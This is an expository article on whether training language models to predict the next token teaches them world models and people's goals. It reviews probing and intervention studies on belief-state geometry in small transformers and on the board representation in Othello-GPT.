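# Does learning to predict human text teach a model about the world and about people's goals?

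## What next-token prediction trains, and the argument that it must teach about the world and about people

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or, in networks that read other kinds of sequence, single characters or moves in a game. Developers train the model by next-token prediction on an enormous body of text that people wrote, without labelling the text or telling the network what it is about. At each point in the text, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens based on the text so far. An optimisation procedure then changes the network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability.

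Researchers disagree about how much a network has to learn to predict the next token well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that good prediction means understanding the reality that produced the token, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning have written that no system that learns from language alone will ever come near human intelligence, as Melanie Mitchell recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025). She also cites a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether some text-only model could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense.

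The dispute covers knowledge of the world a text describes, such as where the pieces stand in a chess game. It also covers knowledge of people, such as what a character wants, what a speaker believes or what a writer is trying to achieve. The argument that predicting text teaches a model about people starts from the everyday observation that we explain what others do by their goals, beliefs and plans, and that these explanations let us predict what they will do.

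### What the loss measures

Training drives down a quantity that researchers call the cross-entropy loss. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the true next token $x_t$ after seeing the tokens before it. With the logarithm to base 2 the unit is the bit. A model that gave the true token a probability of one half pays 1 bit for it, one quarter costs 2 bits, and one in a hundred costs about 6.6.

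Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text, so a model that predicts token by token also has a distribution over entire documents. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the objective this way and adds that, on sufficiently diverse data, it may implicitly yield models of actions, dynamics and interactions. "May" is the right word because two networks that reach the same probabilities by entirely different computations have the same loss. The expected loss is the entropy of the text, which is the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would face, plus a gap that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and training can reduce only the gap.

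This also answers the common dismissal that a language model is "just" predicting tokens. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the objective with evolution, which shaped people for reproduction without making them think about reproduction while doing arithmetic. The post's example is a study in which Anthropic researchers examined how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the network represents quantities such as the position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Nobody could have inferred this mechanism from the objective, and for the same reason nobody can infer from the objective that a network contains a model of the world.

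A base model is a network that has only been through pretraining, the phase in which it learns just to predict its corpus. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training then turns a base model into an assistant or makes it better at tasks, often by reinforcement learning, which changes the weights according to how well an output scored. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 had only prediction training, while current assistants have had a good deal of other training too. An assistant may well predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word and still end it differently, because post-training taught it not to swear. (One hypothesis, the persona selection model, is that post-training mostly picks out a character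 that the base model had already learnt to imitate.) A test on an assistant therefore measures the effects of both phases. Base models, and small networks that researchers trained only on prediction, are better evidence of what prediction alone does.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument from prediction to minds has five steps.

1. Any regularity that raises the probability of the true next tokens lowers the loss. This follows from the formula and needs no experiment.
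2. People wrote the text, and much of it is about people acting in a world. Things that the text never states therefore shape it: a board position, a player's skill, a writer's aim. Researchers call these latent variables. The step is empirical, though hardly anyone disputes it.
3. What people do and say is easier to predict for someone who knows their situation, their beliefs and their goals. This is an empirical claim about people, and its size matters as much as its truth.
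4. A predictor that works these things out from the earlier text will have a lower loss than one that relies on surface patterns. This is empirical too, since it depends on there being no cheaper way to the same probabilities.
5. Training therefore tends to produce networks that represent situations, beliefs and goals. Whether it does is an empirical question about the optimisation procedure, the size and design of the network, and the data.

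The second step needs a qualification, because text records the world as people describe it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) therefore argues that language models imitate people's compressed picture of the world rather than the world itself. This is a handicap for learning physics but much less of one for learning about people, since a writer's mind is about as direct a cause of the text as there can be.

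A short story from Eugene Charniak's doctoral thesis, which Jacob Andreas uses in *Language Models as World Models*, illustrates the third step. Janet and Penny are shopping for presents for Jack. Janet suggests buying him a top, and Penny objects that he already has one. The next sentence begins "He will". Grammar allows thousands of continuations, but a reader who understands what presents are for, and that Penny is trying to talk Janet out of buying the top, expects something about Jack not wanting it or giving it back. Modeling the characters therefore directly reduces prediction loss, measured in bits.

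For the fourth step it helps to write down what an ideal predictor computes. If $c$ is the text so far, $x$ the next token and $g$ a possible goal of the person whose words or deeds come next, then

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_g p(g \mid c)\, p(x \mid g, c).$$

The first factor on the right is an inference about the goal, and the second is a prediction from it. (For a process that passes through hidden states, the equivalent of the first factor is the observer's belief state.) The left-hand side depends only on the text, so the goal adds no information beyond the text, and a giant table listing the right probabilities for every context would predict just as well. But no network could store such a table, and almost every long context is new. Inferring goals is more economical because the same goal leads to similar behavior in many contexts, as when people look for a bread knife in different kitchens.

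Supporters often state the conclusion more strongly than this allows. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* imagines a transcript in which a student asks an old physics professor a question and the professor thinks in silence before answering. It argues that predicting the answer accurately means predicting the silent thoughts, so a model that could do this for a novel question must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. This is persuasive as a conditional, but the conclusion depends on the model actually predicting such answers accurately. A model can gain a large share of the available bits by getting the professor's tone, vocabulary and opening clause right, even if it gets the physics wrong, and how far training goes beyond that point is an open question.

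Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, name two conditions for next-token prediction to teach a network a world model. The text must contain enough information to determine the relevant parts of that model, and the pressure to reduce the loss must be strong enough, over a long enough training run, for the network to acquire them. They write that neither condition can be taken for granted.

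### How strong the pressure is

The loss is an average over tokens, so learning a regularity lowers it by the number of bits saved each time the regularity applies, multiplied by how often it applies. Raising the probability of the right token from 10 to 20 per cent saves 1 bit. If understanding something about human motives saves 1 bit on one token in every 1,000, it lowers the average loss by 0.001 bits per token, which is about 0.03 per cent of a loss of 3 bits per token.

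Learning many other things would reduce the loss by as much. Suppose a standard 500-token software licence appears once in every million tokens of the corpus. If memorising it saves 2 bits on each of its tokens, the total saving is 1,000 bits per million tokens, or again 0.001 bits per token. Spelling, grammar and common phrases apply almost everywhere and reduce the loss far more, so we should expect a network to learn them first. All of these compete for the same finite set of weights.

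Even a tiny average saving adds up, however. Over a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.001 bits per token comes to 10 billion bits, or 1.25 gigabytes, surely more than it would take to write down the insight about motives. A training procedure that compared the total saving with the space needed to store a rule would adopt the rule at once. Neural network training instead changes the weights a little at a time, in directions that reduce the loss from their current values, so a rule that reduces the loss only once many parts are in place can be slow to develop.

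Small networks can move from memorising examples to using a general rule. Millière and Buckner describe a study by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained networks on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face). The networks first memorised the training examples and did badly on new ones. They then developed a general method, which turns numbers into rotations and composes them, but they still did badly on new examples. They did well on these only after weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, had removed the memorised answers. The general method replaced memorisation in this case on a task with one exact rule, and with a penalty that discouraged memorising.

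Training sometimes teaches a model heuristics, which are local rules that predict well on familiar data without representing the underlying state or law. Mitchell describes a network that learned to tell malignant from benign skin lesions partly by looking for a ruler in the photograph, because the malignant cases in its training set more often had one. A 2019 language model seemed able to judge whether one sentence implied another, but it was largely counting shared words, and its accuracy collapsed on sentences where word overlap gave the wrong answer. Mitchell thinks current language models are much less brittle than those systems but still brittle, possibly because they rely on similar shortcuts.

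### What counts as a world model, and what counts as goal inference

A world model is an internal representation that a network uses to make predictions. It captures the state of whatever the text describes and how that state changes. Goal inference means using what an agent does or says to work out what it is trying to achieve. One way to do this is inverse planning, which means finding the goal that would have led a planning agent to act the same way.

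Goal inference is easy to define, but researchers have no agreed meaning for "world model", as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, states at the start. Mitchell describes a useful scale from Andreas, using models of the solar system as examples. The lowest level is a lookup table, which holds fixed answers to fixed questions. Next is a map, which shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. A simulator can compute what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were heavier. People who say that language models "have world models" may mean any of the last three.

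The answer depends on this choice. One much-studied example is a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers can read the board position from its activations, the values its internal units take while it runs.

On the loosest usage, a world model is any system that has a state and predicts the next one. *From Tokens to States* (2026) accordingly treats language models as a special case of world models, with the text so far as the state. The Othello network qualifies under this definition regardless of how it works internally. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires a representation of the current state that a simple function can recover, that is not already present in the input or the output, and that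 affects what the network does. It does not require the network to simulate the results of actions. The Othello network largely meets this stricter definition, but it also relies on brittle heuristics, so the world model explains only part of its behaviour.

Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, also wants the representation to be abstract and efficient to use. She accepts that this network's representation is causal and relevant to the task, but is unsure whether it meets the other two criteria, because a follow-up study found that the network works out the board from many small local rules that would not carry over to, say, a ten-by-ten board. Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, requires an explicit record like the one a video game keeps of its characters, their locations and their belongings, which he says language models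 operate without. The Shanghai team defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes that can take in every kind of sensory data. A network trained only on tokens for board squares does not meet that definition.

These definitions can't be neatly ordered from loose to strict. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly from a stored table of move sequences. The program would pass a test based only on behaviour, but they would deny that it has a model of the game. In much of the public dispute over world models, both sides similarly agree about what the network does but define "world model" differently.

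### Probes and interventions

To learn more than a network's behaviour shows, researchers examine its activations, most often with a probe. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations, and fit the probe to a property they already know, such as whether a given square on a game board is empty. If the probe then succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property.

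Li and colleagues put this in a form precise enough to check. Cut the network in two, so that a first part $f_1$ turns the input into activations and a second part $f_2$ turns activations into the output. Let $\alpha$ stand for the process by which a state of the world $w$ gives rise to the input text, and let $\varphi$ be a simple description of that state. The activations contain a model of the world if some simple function $g$, the probe, recovers the description from them:

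$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w).$$

In practice the equality holds only approximately. The condition is empty without the word "simple", because a powerful enough probe can compute the answer itself. Mitchell was unimpressed by the first Othello results because the probes that worked were small neural networks, which could in principle have reconstructed the board from a record of the moves alone. She changed her mind when Nanda and colleagues got better accuracy from linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations.

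Even a linear probe can mislead, because the structure it finds may already have been in the data in nearly the same form. Li and colleagues observe that counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear representation of things like countries and their capitals. Finding geography in a language model's activations therefore does not show that the network computed it. A sensible control is to test whether the same kind of probe also succeeds on the raw input or on a network with random weights.

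The more serious weakness is that a probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments you could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. They follow a philosophical account in which an activation pattern represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that fits the task, and can misrepresent the feature. A standard probe tests only whether the pattern carries the information.

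Researchers can test whether the network uses the property by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. In one common technique, they run the network on "The capital of France is" and save the activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", replacing one component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Berlin towards Paris, that component carries information the network uses to produce the answer.

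In an early example involving a writer's state of mind, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found a single unit whose value tracked how favourable the review was. Fixing that value while the network wrote made the text positive or negative, depending on the setting. Li and colleagues count this as a causal world model of the reviewer's attitude, though an incomplete one, since attitude alone does not determine the next character. They mention a later paper that questions the unit's role in prediction, but find that paper's results unclear.

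Interventions can also mislead. A crude edit can push a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so any change in the output may just be the result of damage. To check for this, experimenters need to compare the edit with a random one of similar size. An edit that has no effect proves little, because a network can hold the same information in several places, and a later layer can restore what the experimenter removed from an earlier one.

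### Present, used, carries over

Evidence about a network can support three different claims, and arguments about language models most often go wrong by treating evidence for one as evidence for another. Showing that information about a board, a belief or a goal is *present* in the network requires a probe with proper controls. Showing that the network *uses* that information requires an intervention. Showing that it *carries over* requires situations that differ from the training data in a way that makes familiar heuristics fail but leaves the underlying state or goal intact.

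A model can have a representation of the world without using it. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, gave language models a list of fruit names. The list came from a random walk of 48 to 80 steps over a hidden grid with a fruit at every point, so neighbours in the list were neighbours on the grid. The models then saw pairs of fruits that lay two steps apart in one direction and had to apply the same move to a new fruit. Earlier work had found that models do badly at this. When Matsutani and colleagues put complete worked examples before the problem, each with the fruits in different places, accuracy rose in all three Qwen3 base models in their main experiment.

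Yet a probe could read the hidden grid from the activations equally well with and without the examples. Erasing the grid information, compared with erasing random directions, hurt the predictions more when the examples were there. So the model encoded the grid in both cases but made little use of it without the examples. The model builds these maps from its prompt rather than storing them in pretraining, but a probe for stored knowledge could likewise find information that the model hardly uses.

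Carrying over is the hardest of the three to establish and matters most in practice. Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems contain at most local world models, which work for some kinds of input and explain nothing about the rest. In a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Sutskever still described pretraining text as the whole world as people project it onto the page, and he also said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". The two remarks are compatible because text can hold the information and a network can learn much of it in a form that fails in situations the text rarely covers.

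Success on new situations is also limited as evidence, because behaviour alone does not show which representation produced it. The evidence is strongest when all three kinds of result are found for the same property in the same network.

All of this concerns what a network learns about the goals of others. A network models someone's goal if it represents what that person is trying to bring about and uses this to predict them. It has a goal of its own if it chooses its outputs to bring about some result. Evidence that a network does one of these is not evidence that it does the other.

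## Transformers trained on processes with hidden states

An ideal predictor of text would infer the hidden states that shape the text and predict from them. Nobody knows the hidden states behind English, so researchers can't directly check a language model against that ideal. But they can invent a process whose hidden states they know, train a small transformer on its output, and compare the network's activations with what an ideal predictor would have to track.

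### Hidden Markov models and belief states

The process is usually a hidden Markov model (HMM), which has a set of states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a state, possibly the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

A simple hidden Markov model has two states, A and B. It emits "1" with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise emits "0". After each symbol, it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer who starts with even odds on A and B gives the first symbol a 0.55 probability of being "1".

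Suppose it is a "1". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the process was in A when it emitted the symbol is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.818.$$

The process may have switched since then, which brings the probability of A down to about 0.755. The next symbol is therefore "1" with probability 0.755 × 0.9 + 0.245 × 0.2, or about 0.728. An observer who had forgotten the first symbol would expect a "1" with probability 0.55, and their average loss on the second symbol would be about 0.1 bits higher.

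The pair (0.755, 0.245) is the observer's belief state. For an HMM of any size, write the belief state as a row vector $\eta$. Let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, being in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. After the observer sees $x$, the new belief state is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

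where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the total probability of seeing $x$. In the example, $T^{(1)}$ has rows (0.81, 0.09) and (0.02, 0.18), and a single multiplication takes care of both the evidence and the possible switch.

The order of the symbols matters, not just the number of ones. The probability of A is 0.322 after "1" and then "0", but 0.509 after "0" and then "1", because recent symbols reveal more about the current state. An observer who knows the probability table still has to work out the current state from the symbols, which can be much more complicated than the process itself. This example has only two hidden states, but longer histories keep producing new belief states.

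### A fractal in the activations

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer that is given only the symbols comes to represent these beliefs. The paper's first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. Each state corresponds to a different letter. After each transition, the process emits the resulting state's letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

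A belief about three states is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Seeing a letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, with a different copy for each letter. The next letter does the same to those copies, and so on. The beliefs an observer can reach therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. This shape is hard to guess from the strings of letters, which makes it a good test.

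The network was small, with four layers and a context of ten tokens. Shai and colleagues trained it on next-token prediction with freshly generated sequences. They then recorded its residual stream, which is the list of numbers (64 here) that a transformer keeps at each position and to which every layer adds its results. For every possible input they also computed the exact belief state. Finally they used ordinary linear regression to fit a map

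$$b \approx Wa + c$$

from the activations $a$ to the belief state $b$. This is a linear probe whose target is a whole probability distribution. Plotting the mapped activations in the triangle gave a close likeness of the predicted fractal.

A regression on 64 numbers might produce such a pattern from almost any data, so the researchers ran controls. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, which preserves the fractal but breaks its connection with the text, the fitted points all collapsed to the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, the error hardly changed. The fractal also formed gradually during training, and the error of the fit fell as the prediction loss approached its theoretical minimum, as one would expect if better prediction went together with more accurate beliefs.

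Mess3 has a weakness as a test, though, because the belief state can be worked out from the next-token probabilities, which a network has to get right anyway. In the two-state example, the probability that the next symbol is "1" equals 0.2 plus 0.7 times the probability of A, so the first probability determines the second. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that no linear probe can distinguish the next-token probabilities from the belief state in Mess3.

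### Keeping more than the next token needs

The second process in the 2024 paper avoids this problem. RRXOR (Random-Random-XOR) emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, then repeats. Suppose two observers know where the process is in this cycle, but one has just seen a first bit of 0 and the other a first bit of 1. Both give even odds for the second bit. If it is 1, the first observer is certain that the third bit will be 1, and the other is certain that it will be 0. Their belief states therefore already differed after the first bit, even though their next-token probabilities were the same.

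The process has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. A network could merge these without predicting the next token any worse. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between belief states in the trained network's activations with the distances between the true belief states. The R² (the share of the variation in one set of numbers that the other explains; 1 is perfect) was 0.95. It was only 0.31 when they compared the distances in the activations with the distances between next-token probabilities. So the activations differed between histories that call for the same next-token prediction.

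They found this geometry only when they joined the activations from all the layers into one list. No single layer contained it, including the last, where the network only needs the next-token probabilities. Joining the layers also gives the regression several times as many input variables, so the result is somewhat less striking than the one for Mess3.

Shai and colleagues argue that a network would learn this even though its training scores only the next token, because two histories may differ in what they imply about a later token, which the network will eventually have to predict too. For a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a memory of fixed size, a theorem shows that predicting as well as possible requires the memory to hold everything in the past that bears on the future. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is "much less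 obvious".

A transformer can predict text without first summarizing it, because it rereads its whole context at every step. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any function of the past tokens that is as useful for predicting the future as the tokens themselves. The complete text so far trivially satisfies this definition. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) says that being able to look back freely leaves a transformer with "no inherent pressure" to compress its history into a summary. Both papers therefore add a second training objective, in which a small auxiliary network must predict the transformer's next internal state from the current one. The addition suggests that ordinary next-token training does not always produce a good summary.

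A transformer can predict well without representing belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues mention one with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without such a representation. Their finding that trained transformers do represent belief states linearly is therefore about what gradient training tends to produce, and it could have been different.

As their authors say, the 2024 experiments also left open whether the networks use these beliefs. Some of what a probe finds may be left over from earlier computation. A forum post, *Toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*, describes a small transformer trained on sequences in which a coin flip matters only for a while. The network's activations still carried the result of the flip long after it stopped mattering. Erasing the result then did not affect accuracy, but erasing it while it still mattered sharply raised the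 loss.

### How attention approximates the update

The update formula computes each belief from the one before. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, instead adds up contributions from all the earlier positions at once, using weights that cannot be negative. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what belief updating becomes under this restriction. The calculation starts from the prior and, for each token seen so far, adds the change in belief that the token would have caused on its own, shrunk according to how long ago it appeared.

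In the two-state example the shrinking factor is 0.8 per step. A single "1" raises the probability of A by 0.255, so after three in a row the sum is

$$0.5 + 0.255 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) \approx 1.12,$$

which is impossible for a probability. The exact answer is 0.869. Attention alone can therefore only get part of the way.

Piotrowski and colleagues found that transformers trained on Mess3 split the computation in the same way. Just after attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the exact one but was close to the one the sums produce. The feed-forward layer that follows, which works on each position separately, then turned this into the correct shape. The attention weights also fell with distance at the rate the equations require, a factor of 1 − 3x per step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. At x = 0.15, each step back multiplies a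 token's weight by 0.55.

The equations also explain why networks with a single attention head (one set of attention weights) predicted worse when x was above one third. The factor is then negative, so the contributions have to alternate in sign, which one head can't produce. Adding a second head solved the problem. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because the theory accounts for the network's weights as well as its activations. However, it is limited to small networks trained on one family of processes, and the intermediate fractal matched closely over only part of the range of settings.

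### Many hidden variables at once

Language has far more hidden states than a three-state process. A full belief state needs a probability for every combination of hidden circumstances, and each new circumstance multiplies the number of combinations. Shai and colleagues concede that for board games or natural language the belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could represent it only in compressed form.

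One way to compress is to track each hidden variable separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes and merged their outputs into a single token, one of 432. Nothing in the data indicated that a token had parts. Representing a joint belief about all five processes takes 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs take only 10 and lose no information as long as the processes are independent. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the transformer's activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135 to account for the same share. Networks with more than enough dimensions for a joint belief also represented the five beliefs separately.

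The team then replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and tracking each process separately loses information. With 20 per cent noise, the networks still ended up with nearly separate representations. With more noise, their representations first shrank to about 10 dimensions and only later expanded to recover the lost information. Training thus has an inductive bias towards approximate beliefs that need few dimensions. If this bias extends to language, it could matter for modelling people, because what a character wants and what she knows are often correlated. The experiment can't show whether the networks stored more than next-token probabilities, since beliefs and next-token probabilities correspond one to one in these five processes.

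A corpus also mixes many sources. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that a network trained on such a mixture has to infer from the context which source it is reading, and that its ability to adapt to a prompt follows from this. Simplex (2025), the research group to which Shai and Riechers belong, gives the example of 29 coins with different biases. The predictor sees tosses of one coin, which happens to be fair, without knowing which coin it is. Its loss on the first toss is 1 bit. After seeing heads, the ideal predictor gives more weight to coins biased towards heads, and its expected loss rises to about 1.07 bits before falling again over many tosses. The loss of networks trained on such mixtures also rose before it fell. Simplex suggests that kinds of writer could be like the coins, with the opening of a text shifting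 the model's beliefs about who is writing.

### From small processes to language

The experiments with Mess3 and RRXOR took place under favorable conditions. Mess3 has three hidden states and emits three different tokens, while RRXOR has five hidden states and emits two. The experimenters knew the true structure of both processes and could generate as much data as they liked. A corpus of human text, by contrast, is finite and has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

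Shai and colleagues argue that the framework still applies, because an HMM can generate any set of token sequences if it may have infinitely many states. That is true, but we might not recognise those states. Infinitely many different HMMs can generate exactly the same sequences, so data alone cannot identify the real one. The theory gives us a minimal set of distinctions that matter for predicting future tokens. A writer's aim counts only so far as it changes the text, and two aims that always led to the same words would be one state. Different aims usually change the text eventually, which makes this less of a problem, but an ideal predictor's hidden states still need not divide people by goals and beliefs as we do.

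In a recent study, Balcells and colleagues prompted six open language models of roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters with 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model (HMM). They used 40 HMMs and designed 30 of them for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have seen output from those 30 before. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

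These figures somewhat overstate what the models learned. When the team fed in sequences with no memory longer than one token, the probes still scored surprisingly high in most cases, evidently because large activations make low-dimensional targets easy to fit. The main model also typically predicted no more accurately than a simple rule that looks at only the last four or so letters. Better evidence is that in two of the four HMM families, the activations held more information about the belief state than the next-token probabilities could explain. In a third family this was true of about half the settings, and in Mess3, where no surplus is possible, the probes found none.

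The team also replaced the belief state encoded at the last ten positions with a different one, and the model's prediction shifted to what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not produce the shift. So the models use at least part of the belief state to predict tokens in processes they had to work out from the prompt. But next-token probabilities are part of a belief state, and the experiments do not show whether the rest affects predictions of later tokens.

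In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) trained a transformer with 110 million parameters from scratch on text that at least looks like English. A language model wrote the text, 400,000 short documents, while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions at a time. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one lasted about 20 tokens on average before changing to a neighbour. The transformer learned to predict the text without access to the directions.

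A probe on this network identified the active direction 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing and 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up. The fit to the ideal observer's full belief state was much looser than in the small processes, with an R² of 0.49. Most of that fit came from recognising what kind of text had appeared recently. A second network, trained on documents in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, reached 0.41 on the same test. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to the first network having learned which direction tends to follow which. As expected, this difference disappeared before the first change of direction in each document. Jerpelea made no interventions, so it is unknown whether the network uses what the probe found.

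The planted variable is also artificial. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) examines whether models trained on ordinary text form such geometries for hidden states that nobody planted. This harder question is still open.

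## Othello: a board reconstructed from lists of moves

The board game Othello lies between the invented processes above and human language. Its hidden state is the position on the board, which has far more than three possible values, but a short program can compute it exactly from the moves. An ideal observer always knows the position, so its belief state is a single board.

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Black can open on C5, for example, because this traps the white disc on D5 against a black disc on E5. D5 turns black, but the record of the game contains only "C5". A disc may change colour many times during a game, and none of these changes are recorded.

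### A network that sees only moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million weights on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. Each token began as a random vector, so the network began with no information that C4 is next to C5, or that there was a board.

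The researchers trained one version of this network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games between people. They then fitted linear probes and non-linear ones (small neural networks) to read whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the results for each probe at its best layer.

| Training games | Top choice illegal | Linear probe error | Non-linear probe error |
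|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Memorising whole games can't explain the low rate of illegal moves. Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million random games, none of which opened with C5. This excluded a quarter of the game tree. On games the network had never seen, its top choice was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

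The non-linear probes recovered the board from the network trained on random games but did badly on the untrained network, so they were not simply computing the board themselves. The linear probes did hardly any better on the trained network than on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly, but this turned out to be wrong.

### Editing the board

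To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed the board it represented and looked at which moves it then predicted. They gave the network part of a game, chose one square, and decided on a new state for it, such as black instead of white. Call the resulting board $B'$. They then adjusted the activations $x$ at the most recent move by gradient descent,

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

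where $p$ is the probe, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. This is the procedure that normally trains a probe, except that here the probe stays fixed and the activations move.

A single edit was not enough, because the next layer brings in information about the original board from earlier positions in the sequence. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations after the fourth layer and again after each later layer. If $N$ moves were legal on the altered board, they took the network's $N$ most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

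After the activations were edited, the model made an average of 0.12 errors per position on 1,000 test positions, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each wrong move in the list of predictions displaces a right one, so errors come in pairs, and at most 6 per cent of the edits led to any errors. In a second set of 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no sequence of legal moves could produce, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

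The second set is stronger evidence because no list of moves leads to those boards, so the network can't have learnt which moves follow them by remembering similar games. Damage to the network probably doesn't explain the result either, since damage would be unlikely to produce exactly the moves that the altered board allows.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, fitted linear probes to the same network but changed the labels. They labelled an occupied square "mine" if its disc belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. This change raised the accuracy of the best linear probe from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent.

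The reason is a small piece of algebra. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let $s$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is

$$c = m \times s.$$

A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of $m$ and $s$, but not their product. Knowing only that a disc is "mine" doesn't determine its colour, because the player to move changes every turn. A small neural network can compute the product, which is why the non-linear probes succeeded.

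The linear probes for black and white, at 75 per cent accuracy, did little better than a probe that identified every empty square correctly and assigned disc colours at random. Over a whole game, about 30 of the 64 squares are empty on average, or 47 per cent, so such a probe would be right about 73 per cent of the time.

Describing the board as "mine" and "yours" suits the network's task because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players, and the network needs to learn it only once. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attended only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attended only to the opponent's.

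The linear code made the board much simpler to edit. Adding the vector for "mine" to the activations at every layer turned an opponent's disc into the player's own, with an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the vector for "empty" erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

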